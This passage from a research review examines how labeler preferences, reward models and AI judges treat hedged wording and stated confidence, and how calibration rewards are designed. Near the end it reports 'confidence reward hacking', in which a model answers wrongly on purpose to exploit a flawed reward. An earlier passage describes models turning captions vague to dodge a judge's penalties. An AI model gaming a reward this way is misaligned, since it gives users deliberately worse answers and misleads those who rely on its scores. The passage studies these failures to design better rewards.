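Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same preference in four existing datasets, at least one of them synthetic. They searched the answers for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Certainty was also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred doubtful answers 9% less often than plain ones. The datasets therefore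 contain a mild bias against expressed doubt but no bias toward expressed certainty.

A mild bias can still have a large effect after tuning. If 9% is the relative difference between the two win rates, a policy with β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both versions equally often would choose the plain version about 70% of the time. If it is a difference in percentage points, the figure is about 86%. These calculations assume that the answers are otherwise equal, which may not be true in the datasets, because a writer who expresses doubt may also know less.

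However, readers can take plain wording as a sign of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on answers nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A policy that plainly recommends coffee can therefore seem certain without using any confident words.

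These studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and comparable recent tests of labelers' preferences seem to be lacking. A newer experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), measured whether people accept what an AI partner tells them. When the researchers hedged all the wrong statements and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones did not change significantly. When the system chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct statements it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, though the paper does not treat the differences under automatic hedging as statistically significant. Hedges can help people who act on an answer, but this doesn't establish that labelers comparing two answers would choose the hedged one.

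### Reward models penalize doubt more heavily

A reward model trained on such labels can turn a slight bias into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the same kinds of data, with 30 ways of beginning an answer about a country's capital. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings would mean that labelers choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did in the preference data. However, the answers stopped after the opening words, and a reward model may score such unusual text erratically.

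In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and added a prompt saying that answers would include a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then made two copies of the same answer that differed only in the score at the end, with a random score from 7 to 10 in one and a score from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or worse of its pair. A model tuned with DPO, which also defines a reward, had the same bias.

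Policies tuned with PPO or DPO also gave confidence scores near the top of the scale on a common-sense test, while their versions before preference tuning used a wider range. The effect on calibration was less consistent. For Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence in 9 of 12 comparisons, even though the paper describes ordinary PPO as making calibration worse. As with GRPO, higher accuracy explains at least part of this. For example, on grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

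Newer reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on four sets of questions with known answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and compared the models' scores for the two versions. A good reward model should score a correct hedged answer above a wrong plain one. If both answers are wrong, it should score the hedged one higher.

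| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | After correction | Hedged version preferred when both are wrong (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 37.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 2.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 6.1% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 28.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 2.4% |

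Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Accuracy fell least for the OpenAssistant model, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, but that model was much less accurate than the others on a general test, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Skywork Llama 8B, which ranked first on that test's public leaderboard, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 46% of the time on MMLU.

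On PlausibleQA, however, where the wrong options are deliberately plausible, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. It also preferred the hedged version of the correct answer on most questions where it had ranked the answers wrongly, and the plain version on most where it had ranked them correctly. So a reward model can learn to favor hedging where doubt is appropriate, although the other models in this test mostly did not.

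The correction in the table needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain answers, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before computing the reward. The accuracy penalty almost vanished, while average accuracy on a broad test stayed at 70.1%. Afterward, the reward models tended to prefer plain wording when they ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording when they didn't. The researchers did not train policies with the corrected rewards, so the effect on the answers users read is unknown.

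All these tests concern doubt about facts. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" might still score "people are divided on this" well, since the two claims are different. The worked example depends on how the reward model scores the second claim.

### AI judges on divided pairs

Language models also act as judges, either to supply preference labels or to compare finished models. A judge that recognized disagreement could call a tie when annotators disagree about which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues, who classified the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, tested whether judges do this by using the judging prompt from a popular benchmark and counting how often the judge picked a winner.

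| Pairs on which labelers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Had diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significantly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when labelers disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when labelers disagreed, but not when they had strong opposing preferences. It called more ties where people had, so it could detect that two answers were similarly good, but it mostly failed to detect that people would disagree about which was better. Labels from such a judge would record a divided pair as an ordinary win before any reward model was trained on it.

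The form of hedging a judge rewards also matters. For prompts that could mean several things, Zhang and colleagues compared answers that covered several readings with answers that asked the user to clarify. The judge scored each answer on its own, and gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers covering several readings and 6.94 to those asking for clarification. In the worked example, covering several readings would be a hedge with a high *h*, and asking for clarification would be one with a low *h*. Training on these scores would favor long answers to ambiguous prompts, even where a short question would serve the user better. The two groups of answers may also have differed in length and quality, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of asking for clarification on the score.

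Similar results appeared in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. The researchers used one of their reward models to find the benchmark's 50 most divisive prompts and read them. In 21, the models' answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge favored compliance every time. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five of them. Developers who choose models by such scores would select against refusals and clarifying questions, including those that many people want.

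Deployed models seem to hedge little on ambiguous questions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models made 471 attempts to answer questions that lacked necessary context, such as what a word referred to. Only 27 of these attempts (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the missing information first. In the rest, the models asked for clarification or answered as if the question were complete. Across all questions, 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones. Hedges separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

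### Refusals, disclaimers and balanced answers

Tuned models still refuse some requests, attach disclaimers to medical advice and often present both sides of a political dispute. This looks like evidence against the claim that training discourages hedging, and it could also suggest that disagreement among labelers leads to hedged wording.

Random label noise is a poor explanation for hedged wording, because it weakens any preference labelers have for or against the hedge but doesn't create a preference for it. Flipping 20% of the labels in the worked example brings every vote closer to even. This raises the policy's share of hedged answers from 0.5% to 3% at *h* = 1 and lowers it from 98% to 88% at *h* = 3.

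Written guidelines are a more likely source of hedged wording. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often set one consistent policy for cases where people disagree, such as refusing if any user thinks the model should, or asking what an ambiguous request means. They say that systems such as Claude and GPT are instructed not to answer just one reading of an ambiguous prompt. Guidelines can also influence models through the labels. For part of HH-RLHF, labelers were told to compare answers by how harmful they were, regardless of which they would have preferred as users.

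When a guideline favors hedging and labelers also disagree, it can be hard to tell which one caused a hedged answer. Suppose a developer adds a fixed bonus of 0.9 to the learned reward of every two-sided answer. In the example with *h* = 1, the hedge had been 0.45 behind each side and is now 0.45 ahead, so its share rises from 0.5% to 98%. If everyone had instead valued A at 4 and H at 1, the hedge would have been 3 behind without the bonus and 2.1 behind with it, and the policy would almost never use it. An outsider would see hedging on divisive questions and plain answers elsewhere, and might conclude that labelers' disagreement had taught the model to hedge, even though the same disagreement without the bonus would have led it to choose either side about equally often.

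A correlation between hedging and disagreement is not enough to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of a guideline. Researchers could compare questions that divide people equally, only some of which the guideline covers. If a model presents both sides on abortion, which the guideline covers, but firmly recommends a drink, which it doesn't, the guideline is the more plausible cause of the hedging. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on the same labels with and without the guideline.

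Refusals on contested prompts suggest that models also learn from guidelines. On MultiPref prompts where labelers disagreed about whether to comply, the judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiments favored the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Training on labels like these would teach models not to refuse, so models that keep refusing such requests probably learned to do so from something else. Among refusals, the judge favored those that recommended professional help over those that didn't by 77% to 12%, and those without a flat statement of inability over those with one by 71% to 22%. The first preference may help explain why refusals so often come with advice.

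A scoring rule can also encourage hedging when nobody disagrees. If a judge counts false claims in an image caption, a model can avoid penalties by making its claims vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training captioning models, discourages this by multiplying the reward by $e^{-0.1}$ for each uncertain phrase beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length. Five excess phrases cut the reward by 39%. Such hedging results from what the judge penalizes and may be unrelated to human disagreement or the model's uncertainty.

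### Rewards for accurate stated confidence

Developers can reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right, rather than relying on labelers to prefer hedged answers. Leng and colleagues built two such rewards from preference data. Their first method further trains the reward model on two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model learns to give the high-confidence copy a higher reward if labelers chose the answer, and the low-confidence copy a higher reward if they rejected it.

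The second method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during reinforcement learning:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\Delta)\left(s-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, Δ is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%.

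With Llama3-8B answering common-sense questions directly, ordinary PPO had an ECE of 0.173. The extra training lowered this to 0.121 and the adjusted reward lowered it to 0.046, with little change in accuracy. But confidence hardly became more informative about individual answers, with an AUROC of 0.58 for ordinary PPO, 0.56 with the extra training and 0.58 with the adjusted reward. A related version for DPO improved both measures, lowering ECE from 0.177 to 0.051 and raising AUROC from 0.57 to 0.62.

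Neither method would teach a model to report a preference split, because both reward confidence in the preferred answer regardless of the size of the majority. In the drink vote, coffee is the chosen answer in 70 labels and the rejected one in 30, so the extra training would settle at a reward gap of 0.85 in favor of "coffee, high confidence" over "coffee, low confidence". At β = 0.1, a policy that initially stated the two levels equally often would end up stating high confidence 99.98% of the time. The adjusted reward is linear in *s*, so it is highest at full confidence for any answer expected to score above average. The researchers also filtered their extra training data for clear differences between answers, which would tend to remove contested pairs.

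Rewards based on correctness can be more exact. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, so it should answer only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 100 it is 99%. Suppose a developer applied this rule to the drink question and counted an answer as correct if it matched a randomly picked labeler's choice. With labelers split 70/30 in favor of coffee, the best policy would always suggest coffee if the developer set the penalty λ below 2.33, and would always hedge by declining to answer if λ were higher.

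A model can convey more by stating a number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a reward by Damani and colleagues that combines correctness with a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the average reward is highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Scored against one random labeler, coffee with a stated confidence of 70% would earn 0.49 on average, and tea with 30% would earn 0.09. The best behavior is then to suggest coffee every time and report that 70% of people would agree. This is the last of the four behaviors first listed for the drink vote.

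The reward needs the term for correctness because without it, answering "coffee" with 70% confidence would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this kind of exploit confidence reward hacking and prove which pairs of rewards for right and wrong answers prevent it. For example, if the confidence penalty is multiplied by 2, a model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. In their experiments, models exploited such rewards on some questions in practical datasets, while rewards that met the conditions were resistant to this.

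Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to lean toward whichever was penalized less. Their theory assumes that every question has a fixed set of correct answers, so using the votes of randomly chosen labelers as the standard would be a new application of it.

Training may not make a model's stated confidence calibrated, even when calibrated confidence would earn the highest reward. Wang and colleagues found that before such training, three recent open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, and that their confidence was concentrated at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. Training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder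 mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model to use confidence values that it rarely states. Training pushes the model toward a value in proportion to the probability that the model already states it. If a model says "70%" once in a thousand answers, training has few chances to reward that figure, however accurate it would be. The model can reduce its average error by moving between a few high values it already uses, without learning which answers deserve less confidence.

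Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own correctness. If 60% of the samples are right, a correct answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%, so the average target across all samples is still 60%. They train on equal numbers of answers for each target value so that the model learns to state low and moderate confidence. Across 16 tests and five kinds of reinforcement learning, this stage improved calibration and how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed similar.

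For contested questions, the targets could come from vote shares instead of success rates, so that the model would already output probabilities such as 70% when reinforcement learning began. The choice of algorithm would still matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can push predictions of chance outcomes back toward certainty.
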